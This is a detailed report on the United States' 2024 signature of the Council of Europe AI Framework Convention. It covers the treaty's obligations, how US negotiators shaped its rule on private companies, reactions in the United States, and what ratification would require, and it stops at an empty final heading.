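# The United States' Signature of the Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence

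## The treaty and the American signature in Vilnius

On 5 September 2024, in Vilnius, Lithuania, the United States signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It is number 225 in the Council of Europe's treaty series and the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States was one of its ten first signatories, and signed during the last months of President Joe Biden's administration. By late October 2026, the United States had not ratified the Convention and so was not bound by its obligations, and the treaty was not yet in force.

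### The Council of Europe and its observers

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, based in Strasbourg. Its founders signed its Statute in London on 5 May 1949. The Council describes its aim in its treaty summaries as greater unity among its members after the Second World War, for the sake of their common ideals and their economic and social progress.

The Council of Europe is easy to confuse with the European Union, which has 27 member states and includes two similarly named institutions, the European Council and the Council of the European Union. All 27 EU states also belong to the Council of Europe. The EU passes laws that bind its members, such as the AI Act of 2024, whereas the Council of Europe drafts treaties, and each state decides whether to join. The best known of these is the European Convention on Human Rights. The Council of Europe's conventions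 on cybercrime and data protection also gained influence outside Europe, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study of the AI treaty for the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank.

Work on an AI treaty began in 2019, when the Council of Europe set up a temporary committee to find out whether one was feasible. That committee concluded in December 2020 that a new binding treaty would be better than non-binding guidelines or an update of older treaties. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over in 2022 and finished the text in March 2024. The Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body, adopted it on 17 May 2024.

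American officials took part in both committees. The United States is one of five observer states at the Council of Europe, along with Canada, Japan, Mexico and the Holy See. Observers could argue for their positions in the negotiations, but only the 46 member states could vote.

The United States could sign the Convention because it had taken part in the drafting. Article 30 of the certified copy (Council of Europe, 2024) opens the Convention to the organisation's member states, the European Union, and non-member states that "participated in its elaboration". Eleven non-members qualified: the five observers, plus Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. Under Article 31, a state that stayed out of the drafting, as China did, must wait until the Convention is in force and then receive an invitation, which any existing Party can block.

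### What a Party takes on

A "Party" is a state, or the European Union, that has ratified the Convention and for which it is in force. A Party's obligations are fairly general because this is a framework convention. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), a commentary on a University of North Carolina law journals site, uses the Economic Commission for Europe's definition of a framework convention. This United Nations body defines it as a legally binding agreement in which the parties make broad commitments and leave the details to national legislation or other instruments.

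Nearly every obligation in the Convention begins with "Each Party shall", so the duties fall on governments and the EU. Companies have no obligations under the Convention itself and would be affected only through the national law of a country that had joined. Governments must apply the Convention to their own public authorities and to contractors acting for them. For other companies, governments have a choice of methods, which the negotiators argued over at length. National security activities are exempt, subject to conditions, and national defence is entirely outside the treaty.

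The Convention repeatedly requires each Party to "adopt or maintain" measures to give effect to its provisions, so a country whose existing laws already do this need not pass new ones. Article 1 also allows the measures to vary with the severity and probability of harm, so a government may apply lighter measures to a spelling checker than to a system that ranks asylum claims.

Chapter III contains seven principles, and their wording differs in strength. Three require a Party to have measures that "ensure" a result. They cover transparency and oversight, including the identification of AI-generated content (Article 8), accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Article 9), and privacy and personal data (Article 11). Article 7 requires measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. The wording on equality is slightly weaker, requiring a Party to act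 "with a view to ensuring" that AI activities respect the prohibition of discrimination. For reliability, a Party takes measures "as appropriate". Article 13, on safe innovation, hardly imposes a duty, since it only calls on governments to allow controlled environments in which developers can test systems under official supervision.

The articles on remedies are more concrete. Suppose a welfare office refuses a claim because an AI system gave the claimant a low score. Article 14 requires the government to have measures in place so that the office keeps relevant information about the system and, where appropriate, gives it to the claimant. The information must be sufficient for the claimant to contest the decision, and there must be an effective way to complain to a competent authority. However, the duty to provide remedies goes only as far as the country's other international obligations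 already require, and it must fit the domestic legal system. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards for people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects. It also requires governments to "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine rather than a human, as appropriate for the context.

Article 16 requires each Party to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must apply repeatedly over a system's life and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of people whose rights are at stake and require tests before first use and after significant changes. The Convention does not list forbidden uses, but each government must assess for itself whether it needs a moratorium or a ban on uses that it considers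 incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Each Party must also set up at least one oversight mechanism, or designate an existing body as one, under Article 26. The mechanism must work independently and impartially and have the powers, expertise and resources for the task. Under Article 24, each Party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it has applied the Convention to public authorities and dealt with the risks from private companies. The Conference, a meeting of all the governments that have joined, can make recommendations and help to settle disputes. A Party from outside the Council of Europe must help to pay for its work.

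Little else would compel a reluctant government to comply. The Convention has no court of its own, and Parties settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* noted that the treaty sets no particular sanction for non-compliance and cited lawyers at Bird & Bird, who thought the lack of strict enforcement criteria could limit its effect. A Party can also leave with a little over three months' notice. The Convention is binding under international law, but much of its practical force would depend on national oversight bodies and pressure from other governments.

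### The signing and the American reasons

The ceremony took place during a conference of Council of Europe justice ministers. Richard Verma, the Deputy Secretary of State for Management and Resources, signed for the United States. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, represented the EU, according to *The European Commission signs historic Council of Europe Framework Convention* (EEAS, 2024), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service. The other eight signatories that day, as the Council of Europe announced, were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino and the United Kingdom. Lithuania, the host, did not sign in its own name. Its justice minister, Dobrowolska (2024), told the guests that the Convention would solidify a requirement for human rights impact assessments and enforce standards of transparency and accountability.

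The US State Department (2024) explained the signature the same day in a statement from its spokesperson, Matthew Miller. Its two main reasons were that the Convention is the first treaty to define "a shared baseline for rights-respecting AI activities by governments" and that it affirms that existing human rights obligations apply to AI. Miller added that the Convention codifies principles the United States had long supported, naming accountability, non-discrimination, privacy and reliability.

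The statement refers to "AI activities by governments" and does not mention companies. The Convention also obliges governments to address risks from private companies, though it gives them much more latitude in how they do so. An American who read only the statement would have thought the treaty was about how states use AI, which was close to the scope American negotiators had wanted.

News India Times' *Deputy Secretary Richard Verma reaffirms commitment to support Ukraine, other countries* reproduced Verma's brief post on X, in which he said he was "honored to sign" and repeated the department's line about an "enduring commitment" to AI that supports human rights and democratic values. The signing came early in a longer tour. Verma also discussed Russian aggression and support for Ukraine with Lithuania's deputy foreign minister, then continued to Ukraine, Poland, Slovakia and Austria.

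Drawing on interviews for the Global Public Policy Institute, Hoxtell also identifies more strategic motives. American officials saw a chance to align the world's first binding AI treaty with US interests. They also wanted like-minded democracies to agree on what a democratic state should and should not do with AI, and the Biden administration believed that a binding text could build that consensus. This consensus could then help the United States compete with rivals such as China.

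Hoxtell cites only one interview for the motive concerning China, and Miller's statement contains nothing about it. The wish for agreement among democracies has better support, since it fits both the interviews and the public language about "building consensus". Neither source suggests that the administration expected the Convention to change American law much.

### From signature to entry into force

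A state that signs a treaty formally endorses its text but is not yet bound by its obligations. Signature still has some legal consequences, which in the American case depend partly on US law. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, by completing its domestic procedure and depositing a document confirming this with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. Even then, the obligations begin only once the treaty is in force.

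Article 30 requires five signatories to ratify the Convention before it can enter into force, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The Convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, and the group included three member states, the three months would end on 10 April and the Convention would enter into force on 1 May. For a signatory that ratifies later, the same waiting period runs from the date it deposits its own ratification.

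On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 20 states and the European Union as signatories.

| Date of signature | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, European Union, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, United States |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro |
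| 11 February 2025 | Canada, Japan |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine |
| 2 September 2025 | Uruguay |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania |

Only the European Union had ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026 in Chișinău, Moldova, during a session of the Committee of Ministers (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is a signatory but not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. Four more are needed, at least three of them from member states, so an American ratification could be the fourth but could not replace any of those three.

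The EU signed on behalf of its 27 members, so the table doesn't list any of them separately. Unless an EU country signs on its own, the three required ratifications by Council of Europe member states must come from the fifteen European signatories outside the EU, which include the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Ukraine, San Marino and Andorra. None of the fifteen ratified in the first two years.

Some commercial websites misreport the Convention's status. In August 2025 no signatory had ratified it, and France has never signed in its own name. Yet *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), a page on the website of the company BABL AI, carries an update from that month announcing that the Convention had enough ratifications to enter into force on 1 November 2025, including those of the United Kingdom, France and Norway. Claims that more than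 50 states signed the Convention are also wrong, and probably come from confusion with the negotiations, in which 57 states and the EU took part.

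## How United States negotiators shaped the rule on private companies

The main dispute in the negotiations was whether governments that joined the Convention would have to apply it to private companies. Hoxtell describes two competing models. The United States supported an opt-in model, under which the treaty would cover companies only where a government chose to include them. The European Commission supported an opt-out model, under which it would cover companies unless a government chose to exempt them. The final text, which does not quite follow either model, requires every Party to address the risks that private companies' AI systems create but lets each decide how, largely because of American pressure.

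### The early drafts

The negotiations began from a text that covered companies. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) was a proposal by the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, who chaired the Committee on Artificial Intelligence. It applied to AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". It defined AI "providers", who develop systems, and AI "users", who use them under their own authority. Companies could be either, and governments would have had to impose duties on both where a system posed significant risks. People whose rights an AI decision affected would have had a right to human review.

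The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, kept private actors within the treaty's scope. It added a chapter on AI in essential areas such as health, housing, employment and finance, which included obligations relating to both public bodies and companies.

Governments already disagreed in 2022 about whether the treaty should cover the private sector. On its page *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, published delegations' comments on the zero draft from that September. Several delegations wanted the treaty to cover the private sector, but the United Kingdom did not ask for this. The wording quoted above shows that Statewatch is wrong to describe the zero draft as a public-sector text.

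### The closed drafting group

In September 2022, the committee set up a smaller group, limited to potential Parties, to draft the treaty. Civil society groups and companies could still attend the committee's plenary meetings as observers. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) records that, before the committee next met in January 2023, six observer organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had written to the chair asking to join the group or at least watch it work. At the meeting, four member states supported closer observation, but the committee kept the group closed. Schneider offered to hold a plenary before and after each drafting session, where observers could comment on the new text.

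The official report does not mention the United States, but the news outlet Euractiv reported that month that the Americans had asked for the closed group "to avoid countries' positions becoming public", in a passage that Statewatch quotes. Euractiv's anonymous sources also said that the committee had never formally decided the matter in September, and that the secretariat, under American pressure, had recorded the proposal as a decision. The official report contradicts them on this point. The committee formally upheld the arrangement in January.

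The claim that the closed group was an American idea therefore depends on anonymous sources. Hoxtell records only that the United States and the Commission both agreed to limit the role of outsiders. Officials told him that states would work faster and speak more candidly on their own, and that leaks had been complicating the talks.

Secrecy also limits what anyone can establish about the rest of the negotiations. In the legal analysis *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) reports asking the committee's secretariat for the preparatory documents and being told that these, including the positions of individual states, were not public. This is normal for the Council of Europe, whose Committee of Ministers in 1965 rejected a proposal to publish such papers. The published drafts show how the text changed, but evidence of which government wanted each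 change comes mainly from leaks and interviews.

### The American and European cases

American negotiators made clear from the start that they could accept binding rules only for AI used by government or by companies working on its behalf. Hoxtell, drawing on interviews, attributes this to the limits of the administration's powers. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI and had passed no general law on it. The administration could issue executive orders, but only within existing law. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, applied largely to federal agencies. Contractors were less of a problem because Congress had already given the executive branch authority over them. A treaty duty to regulate all other companies would have committed the United States to laws that Congress might not pass.

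The opt-in model also had a political advantage for Washington, because an opt-out would have required the United States to announce that it was exempting its companies from a human rights treaty. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position.

The Commission argued that a treaty that didn't cover companies would do little about AI's effects on society. It wanted the Convention to establish that both companies and public administrations have responsibilities, even if governments had some freedom in how to enforce them. This matched the EU's AI Act, which regulates both. In early 2023, the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, described the goal as a "flexible framework convention" consistent with the Act.

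The AI Act also made it easier for the EU to compromise, because a weaker treaty would not lower the standards that companies in Europe would have to meet under the Act. Hoxtell writes that the Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, thought broad participation mattered more than an ambitious text.

Companies took little part in the argument. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the private-sector participants, but Hoxtell found that they realised early that the treaty would create no direct obligations for them. Their attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. Some American industry groups were more worried, and SIIA (2024), a software industry association, urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken to keep binding private-sector standards out of the treaty.

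### From the July 2023 draft to the March compromise

The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July, dropped the phrase about "public or private actors" and the definitions of providers and users. Stoyanova interprets these changes as ending direct regulation of private actors, but the new article on scope covered any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever operated it. That article was only a proposal by the chair, which the committee had not yet discussed, so the treaty's coverage of private actors remained unsettled.

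By 18 December, negotiators had three options before them, which appear in the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023):

- Option A kept the July approach and did not distinguish between public and private actors.
- Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them, and required "appropriate steps" for private entities.
- Option C covered all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, but required governments only to "address progressively" the risks from private entities.

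None of these would have let a government ignore private companies altogether, as a pure opt-in would.

The talks stalled at the plenary of 23–26 January 2024. According to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a law firm's summary, the United States and its allies, including Israel, threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. The United States had no vote, but it could withhold its signature. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* observed that the treaty would have less power and reach without the signatures of the United States, Canada and Japan.

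That January, hundreds of AI experts opposed the exemption in an open letter sponsored by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. In another letter, addressed to Blinken, the signatories proposed that the United States seek an exception for itself from any provision that conflicted with American law. The alternative, they wrote, was "to ask every other nation at the table to sacrifice safeguards". *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, a body of national parliamentarians, quotes this second letter.

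The compromise came in March. Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic parliamentarian who had attended several plenary meetings for the Assembly, wrote that the closed drafting group settled the scope at the very last stage and that the plenary received it "with no time for meaningful analysis and debate". The compromise combined Option B's separation of public and private activity with Option C's duty to "address" private-sector risks, but without the word "progressively". It also required each government to declare how it would carry out this duty, a requirement Hoxtell credits to the Commission.

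### What Article 3(1) requires

Article 3(1)(a) covers public authorities and private actors acting on their behalf. The treaty's Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) defines public authorities broadly, including regional and municipal bodies as well as national ones. Companies working under a contract with a public authority also fall under this rule. The boundary may still cause disputes because, as Stoyanova notes, it is unclear exactly when a company acts "on behalf" of the state.

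Article 3(1)(b) covers all other private actors. In the Council of Europe's certified text, each Party "shall address risks and impacts" from these actors' AI activities in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose. A Party can do this by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors, or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must state its choice in a declaration when it signs or ratifies, and may amend the declaration at any time. It cannot use this flexibility to reduce its existing international human rights obligations.

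The treaty does not define "other appropriate measures". The Explanatory Report says that a government must adopt or maintain measures to deal with the risks, not merely acknowledge them. These need not include new legislation, and a government may use "administrative and voluntary measures". This suggests that a government could rely at least partly on voluntary commitments by companies. The Explanatory Report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so another Party could still argue that such commitments were inadequate. The drafters also expected governments that choose this method to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolves.

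Stoyanova finds the two methods hard to tell apart, since a government has considerable freedom under both. But she argues that Article 3(1)(b) gives states a positive obligation to regulate private actors, including through measures to prevent harm.

### One hiring system under three declarations

Software that ranks job applicants shows how the rule would work. The Explanatory Report lists staff recruitment among the uses of AI that could affect human rights. This example assumes that the Convention is in force and that Norway, Ukraine and the United States have all ratified it.

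If a federal agency used the software to choose its staff, the United States would have to apply the Convention to that use. For example, it would need measures to assess the software's risks and to give applicants a way to complain if the software violated their rights. The same would apply if the agency paid a recruitment firm to rank the applicants, because the firm would be acting on the agency's behalf. Norway and Ukraine would have the same duties for their own agencies and contractors. But if the recruitment firm used the software to hire its own accountants, the firm would probably count as an ordinary private employer.

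A country's obligations under the convention regarding private employers, such as supermarket chains, depend on its declaration. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. It would therefore need measures on transparency, risk assessment and remedies that covered a supermarket's job applicants too. The supermarket's duties would come from Norwegian law.

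Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed, without specifying any. It would have to address the risk that the supermarket's software discriminates, but it could do so by, for instance, enforcing a general equality law or issuing guidance to employers.

If the United States made the same choice as Ukraine, it could cite its existing laws against employment discrimination and voluntary commitments by software companies. The drafters expressly accepted that laws which apply regardless of technology can help implement the Convention. A job applicant rejected by an American supermarket might therefore gain no new protection from the treaty.

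The United States has not said which method it would choose. In October 2026, the treaty record at Overheid.nl listed declarations only by Norway, Ukraine and the EU. The rules allow a government to wait until ratification to make one. When it ratified, the EU declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors through the AI Act.

### Opt-in, opt-out or loophole

Hoxtell calls the outcome an opt-in because the Convention's full obligations extend to ordinary companies only if a government chooses to apply them. It could also be called an opt-out, because every Party has a duty concerning private companies, and a government that does not want to apply the Convention's own rules to them must declare that it will use other measures.

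Article 3 requires each government to choose a method for dealing with private companies and declare it, so neither "opt-in" nor "opt-out" describes the rule exactly. A government that did nothing would have no duties concerning private companies under a true opt-in, and all of them under a true opt-out. The United States kept its freedom over how to regulate companies without having to announce an exemption. The Commission secured a binding duty that includes the private sector and a public statement of each government's method.

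The Parliamentary Assembly thought this conceded too much. Its opinion of 18 April 2024, which it reported as unanimous, called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole". Private entities develop and use many AI systems, and the Assembly pointed out that European human rights law already requires states to protect people against abuses by private actors. It urged all Council of Europe member states to apply the Convention fully to companies. Before the final negotiating session, Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch had warned that the treaty would be "a blank check for Big Tech" if it did not reliably protect people from private companies' AI.

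Supporters of the compromise thought wide membership justified it. Schneider argued that the treaty had to be binding but flexible enough for countries with different legal systems to join. Ævarsdóttir criticized the treaty's scope but also saw its global reach as part of its value. The argument for wide membership is stronger if countries outside Europe ratify the treaty. The compromise made it possible for the United States to sign, but the Convention will not cover American companies' AI in the United States unless the country becomes a Party. Even then, most of that AI may remain outside it.

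### National security

The United States wanted a broader treaty on national security than the EU did. Hoxtell's interviewees said that American officials argued for covering national security uses of AI because states that respect human rights should not use national security to justify exceptions. Hoxtell cites only one interview for a second motive, which was to keep out countries such as China unless they accepted limits on these uses.

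The Commission could not agree to include national security in the Convention because EU governments had given it no mandate to do so. They insisted that national security was their own responsibility and had already secured its removal from the AI Act. The United States eventually gave way. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, which summarises reporting by Euractiv, also attributes the exemptions to the Commission's wish to align the treaty with the AI Act. The interviews and the press coverage point to the EU as the main source of the exemption.

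Under Article 3(2), a Party need not apply the Convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, "with the understanding that" these activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The wording became looser during the negotiations. Three of the four versions in the December 2023 draft covered only "essential" national security interests, and allowed the exemption only "if" the activities complied with international law. The final text omits "essential" and makes compliance with international law less clearly a condition. Under the Explanatory Report, the Convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. It also covers a system with both security and other uses when an authority uses it for the other purposes.

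The exclusion of national defence in Article 3(4) borrows its wording from the Council of Europe's 1949 Statute.

Rights groups had opposed such exemptions since at least July 2023, when ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) presented a joint civil society statement against them. A later open letter in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* asked the EU and the negotiating states to reject "blanket exemptions" for security and defence. The Parliamentary Assembly proposed deleting the separate defence exclusion and letting governments restrict the Convention only where necessary for national security or defence. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty a month later without either change.

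## Reactions in the United States and what ratification would require

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, ran the main American campaign over the Convention. Its founder, Marc Rotenberg, took part in both of the Council of Europe's AI committees. CAIDP first opposed the exemption for companies and later urged governments to ratify the compromise. The signature drew little other reaction. Policy analysts doubted that the treaty would change much, and companies expected no new duties.

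### The campaign for the treaty

On 17 January 2023, CAIDP, AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials protested against the closed drafting group, saying they had contributed to the Council of Europe's work for more than two years. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reproduces their statement. A year after the protest, CAIDP sponsored the open letter against the exemption.

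In the week the negotiators finished, Merve Hickok, CAIDP's president, and John Shattuck, who teaches diplomacy at Tufts University, argued in *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the treaty should cover companies. They cited biased outcomes from private AI systems in hiring, credit, insurance and health care. They also found the American position inconsistent, because the United States had led work on the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and those principles do not distinguish between public and private systems. But the principles are not binding, so a government could endorse them without promising laws that Congress might refuse to pass.

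They proposed a treaty that covered companies everywhere, but the United States could "take a derogation", or exemption, when it ratified. Countries that had difficulty aligning with the treaty could also have more time. The final text instead allows no reservation about companies, and Article 3 gives every country a choice of methods for covering them.

Once governments began to sign the treaty, CAIDP supported it despite this outcome. CAIDP's *Endorse the AI Treaty!* asks the public to call for ratification "as soon as possible". One endorser, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, was "very happy" to see the treaty signed and called it "a ground level of agreement". According to Hickok and Shattuck, Russell had earlier told the negotiators that a treaty that did not cover private-sector AI would ignore the greatest risk to public safety. CAIDP was still campaigning a year after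 the signature, when its *Statement to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2025) reported support from dozens of affiliated experts.

### Lawyers, analysts and companies

American legal commentary was brief and mildly favourable. A comment from the American Society of International Law welcomed the treaty as a framework for redressing human rights violations and suggested that the European Court of Human Rights might draw on it. The court's use of the treaty would not help Americans with complaints against their own government, because the court has no jurisdiction over the United States.

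The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, was more enthusiastic. Its *Five Promising Cybersecurity Measures from the First Ever International AI Treaty* praised the treaty for building consensus without rules strict enough to stifle innovation. It also argued that regular risk assessment would help organisations respond to new cyber threats.

Other analysts thought the flexibility made the treaty weak. Mina Narayanan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called it "light on details" in GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first “binding” treaty on AI*, though she found its provisions for filing complaints and contesting AI decisions somewhat novel. Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told the same outlet that the treaty was not especially binding and attributed this partly to American and British lobbying for a lighter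 approach.

Business representatives had concluded during the talks that the treaty would not regulate companies directly. Hoxtell found that they focused on a narrow definition of AI and on consistency with the OECD principles and the EU's AI Act. Barry O'Sullivan, a computer scientist at University College Cork, also told Newsweek that the treaty would not directly regulate American companies (reproduced in Insight Centre's *Prof Barry O’Sullivan talks to Newsweek about international AI Convention*, 2024).

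PYMNTS's *Global AI Treaty Sparks Debate on Innovation vs. Regulation* quoted Jacob Laurvigen, chief executive of the AI company Neuralogics, who feared that complex compliance rules would slow the deployment of new products. Kamal Ahluwalia, president of Ikigai Labs, instead expected the treaty to encourage more ethical development. Laurvigen's fear would be justified only if a government chose to implement the treaty through new rules for companies, which the United States would not have to do.

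PYMNTS quoted four executives, GZERO Media quoted two analysts, and R Street Institute described the reactions of experts and researchers. None of them quoted a member of Congress. This is only weak evidence that Congress was indifferent, since legislators may have commented in letters or speeches that the press did not report. But the signature gave Congress nothing to vote on, and it came two months before a presidential election.

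### What the signature commits the United States to

Signing did not oblige the United States to apply the Convention. But under customary international law, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not, in the interim, do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains this rule. The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it, though American governments have generally accepted the rule as custom.

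The interim duty is much narrower than a duty to comply. If two countries signed a treaty for the return of a painting, the country holding it would breach the duty by burning the painting before ratifying, because the treaty could then no longer achieve anything. An equivalent breach is hard to imagine for the AI Convention, which aims to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A federal agency that used an untested AI system after September 2024 would probably not have breached the duty, because the United States could still introduce proper testing when it ratified.

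A state can end the duty by making clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States has done this at least twice:

- **The Rome Statute.** The Clinton administration signed this treaty, which created the International Criminal Court, on 31 December 2000. On 6 May 2002, John Bolton, an under secretary of state in the George W. Bush administration, informed the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to join and so had no legal obligations arising from its signature.
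- **The Arms Trade Treaty.** The Obama administration signed this treaty on international weapons sales in September 2013 and sent it to the Senate in December 2016. In April 2019, President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw its signature, and asked the Senate to return the treaty. His administration notified the UN that July in almost the same words as Bolton's letter.

This is often called "unsigning", but the UN's treaty records still list both signatures, with notes about the letters. A country listed as a signatory may therefore no longer accept the interim duty. For the AI Convention, the equivalent letter would go to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. In both earlier cases, the administration acted without a vote in Congress.

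### The Senate or an executive agreement

Under the Constitution, the president may make a treaty with the advice and consent of the Senate. The president sends the text to the Senate, whose Foreign Relations Committee considers it first. The full Senate then votes on a resolution of approval, which can include conditions. If two thirds of the senators present vote in favour, the president may ratify the treaty but does not have to. With all 100 senators voting, approval requires 67 votes, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s.

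A treaty can fall short of the two-thirds Senate vote that ratification requires even when it closely resembles American law. The Obama administration argued that the United States could join the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities without new legislation, since American law already protected disabled people. In December 2012, the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour, five votes short.

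The alternative is an executive agreement, which binds the United States internationally but does not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department recognises three sources of authority for such agreements: an earlier treaty that the Senate approved, a statute, and the president's own constitutional powers.

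An earlier treaty would be a weak basis for joining the AI Convention. The Supreme Court once upheld an executive agreement on criminal jurisdiction over American forces in Japan, partly because a security treaty already provided for such agreements and the Senate knew that one was planned. The United States has no comparable treaty on AI. Existing statutes are a more promising basis. The Congressional Research Service found that the State Department most often cited statutes as the authority for executive agreements in its published reports, and that some of these statutes did not explicitly authorise an agreement. A president could argue that existing laws on federal agencies already allowed the government to meet the convention's obligations. The Obama administration reasoned similarly in 2013 when it joined the Minamata Convention, a treaty on mercury pollution, without a Senate vote.

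The AI Convention would allow either route, because Article 30 refers to "ratification, acceptance or approval" and leaves the domestic procedure to each country. American practice suggests that it would go to the Senate. Under the State Department's Foreign Affairs Manual, officials choosing between the routes consider whether an agreement is intended to affect state laws, whether it needs new legislation, and how the United States has handled similar agreements. The AI Convention covers state and local authorities as well as federal ones, and the Senate approved the main UN human rights treaties that the United States has joined.

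It is unclear which route the Biden administration intended to take. The State Department did not mention ratification in its statement on the signature. Among commentators, R Street Institute wrote that the treaty had to go to the Senate and that the administration had announced no timetable, and the American Society of International Law also expected a legislative vote. Hoxtell's chronology of the treaty, published in November 2025, lists no submission to the Senate.

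Congress should have received the convention's text. Since a 2022 amendment, the Case-Zablocki Act has required the Secretary of State to send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the agreements signed in the previous month, including those not yet in force, and to explain the legal authority for each. However, the State Department has until 120 days after an agreement enters into force to publish this information, so the public might not learn from these reports which legal route the government intended to use until the United States had already joined.

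### The ban on reservations

Article 34 of the AI Convention allows only one reservation, which concerns federal states. The Senate has had more freedom with earlier human rights treaties. The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992 with five reservations, including one to protect free speech under the Constitution. In 1994, it joined the UN convention against racial discrimination with a reservation refusing any obligation to regulate private conduct beyond what American law required. The Senate could not add the free speech or private conduct reservation to the AI Convention.

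The Convention's wording makes such reservations less necessary. Article 3 leaves room for a lighter approach to private companies. Article 6 lets each Party implement the principles in Chapter III in a way that suits its legal system. The United States could therefore argue that the principle on identifying AI-generated content does not require labelling rules that violate the First Amendment.

Article 10(2) could be harder for some senators to accept. It commits each Party to measures against inequality to achieve "fair, just and equitable outcomes", in line with the Party's existing human rights obligations. A senator who opposed policies aimed at equal outcomes could argue that those existing obligations limit the duty, but could not exclude the paragraph.

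The Senate could still attach understandings, which set out how the United States interprets a provision, and declarations, such as one stating that people cannot enforce the treaty directly in American courts. But the Vienna Convention defines a reservation by its effect, whatever a state calls it. If an "understanding" removed a duty under Article 10(2), other Parties could object that it was a prohibited reservation.

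The Senate can approve a treaty that bans reservations. In 1992, it approved the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which permits none. Like the AI Convention, that treaty left most of the detail to national governments or later agreements.

### How the federal clause would work

The one permitted reservation could greatly reduce the treaty's reach in the United States. Without it, the United States would have to ensure that state agencies met the Convention's requirements, because the treaty's definition of public authorities includes regional bodies. This would cover, for example, a state unemployment office that uses AI to flag claims as fraudulent.

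Article 33 lets a federal country accept obligations only as far as they fit its division of powers, provided that the Convention still applies to the central government. For matters under the states' jurisdiction, the federal government would have to inform state authorities of the relevant provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. The clause suits the American system because the Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot order states to pass laws. But state and local governments run most police forces, schools and welfare offices, and much of the government AI that affects Americans could therefore remain outside the treaty's binding rules.

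A country can make this reservation only when it signs or ratifies. The Dutch government's register entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists no American reservation with the 2024 signature. The United States would therefore have to make the reservation when it ratifies or accept the obligations in full.

### Existing law, oversight and cost

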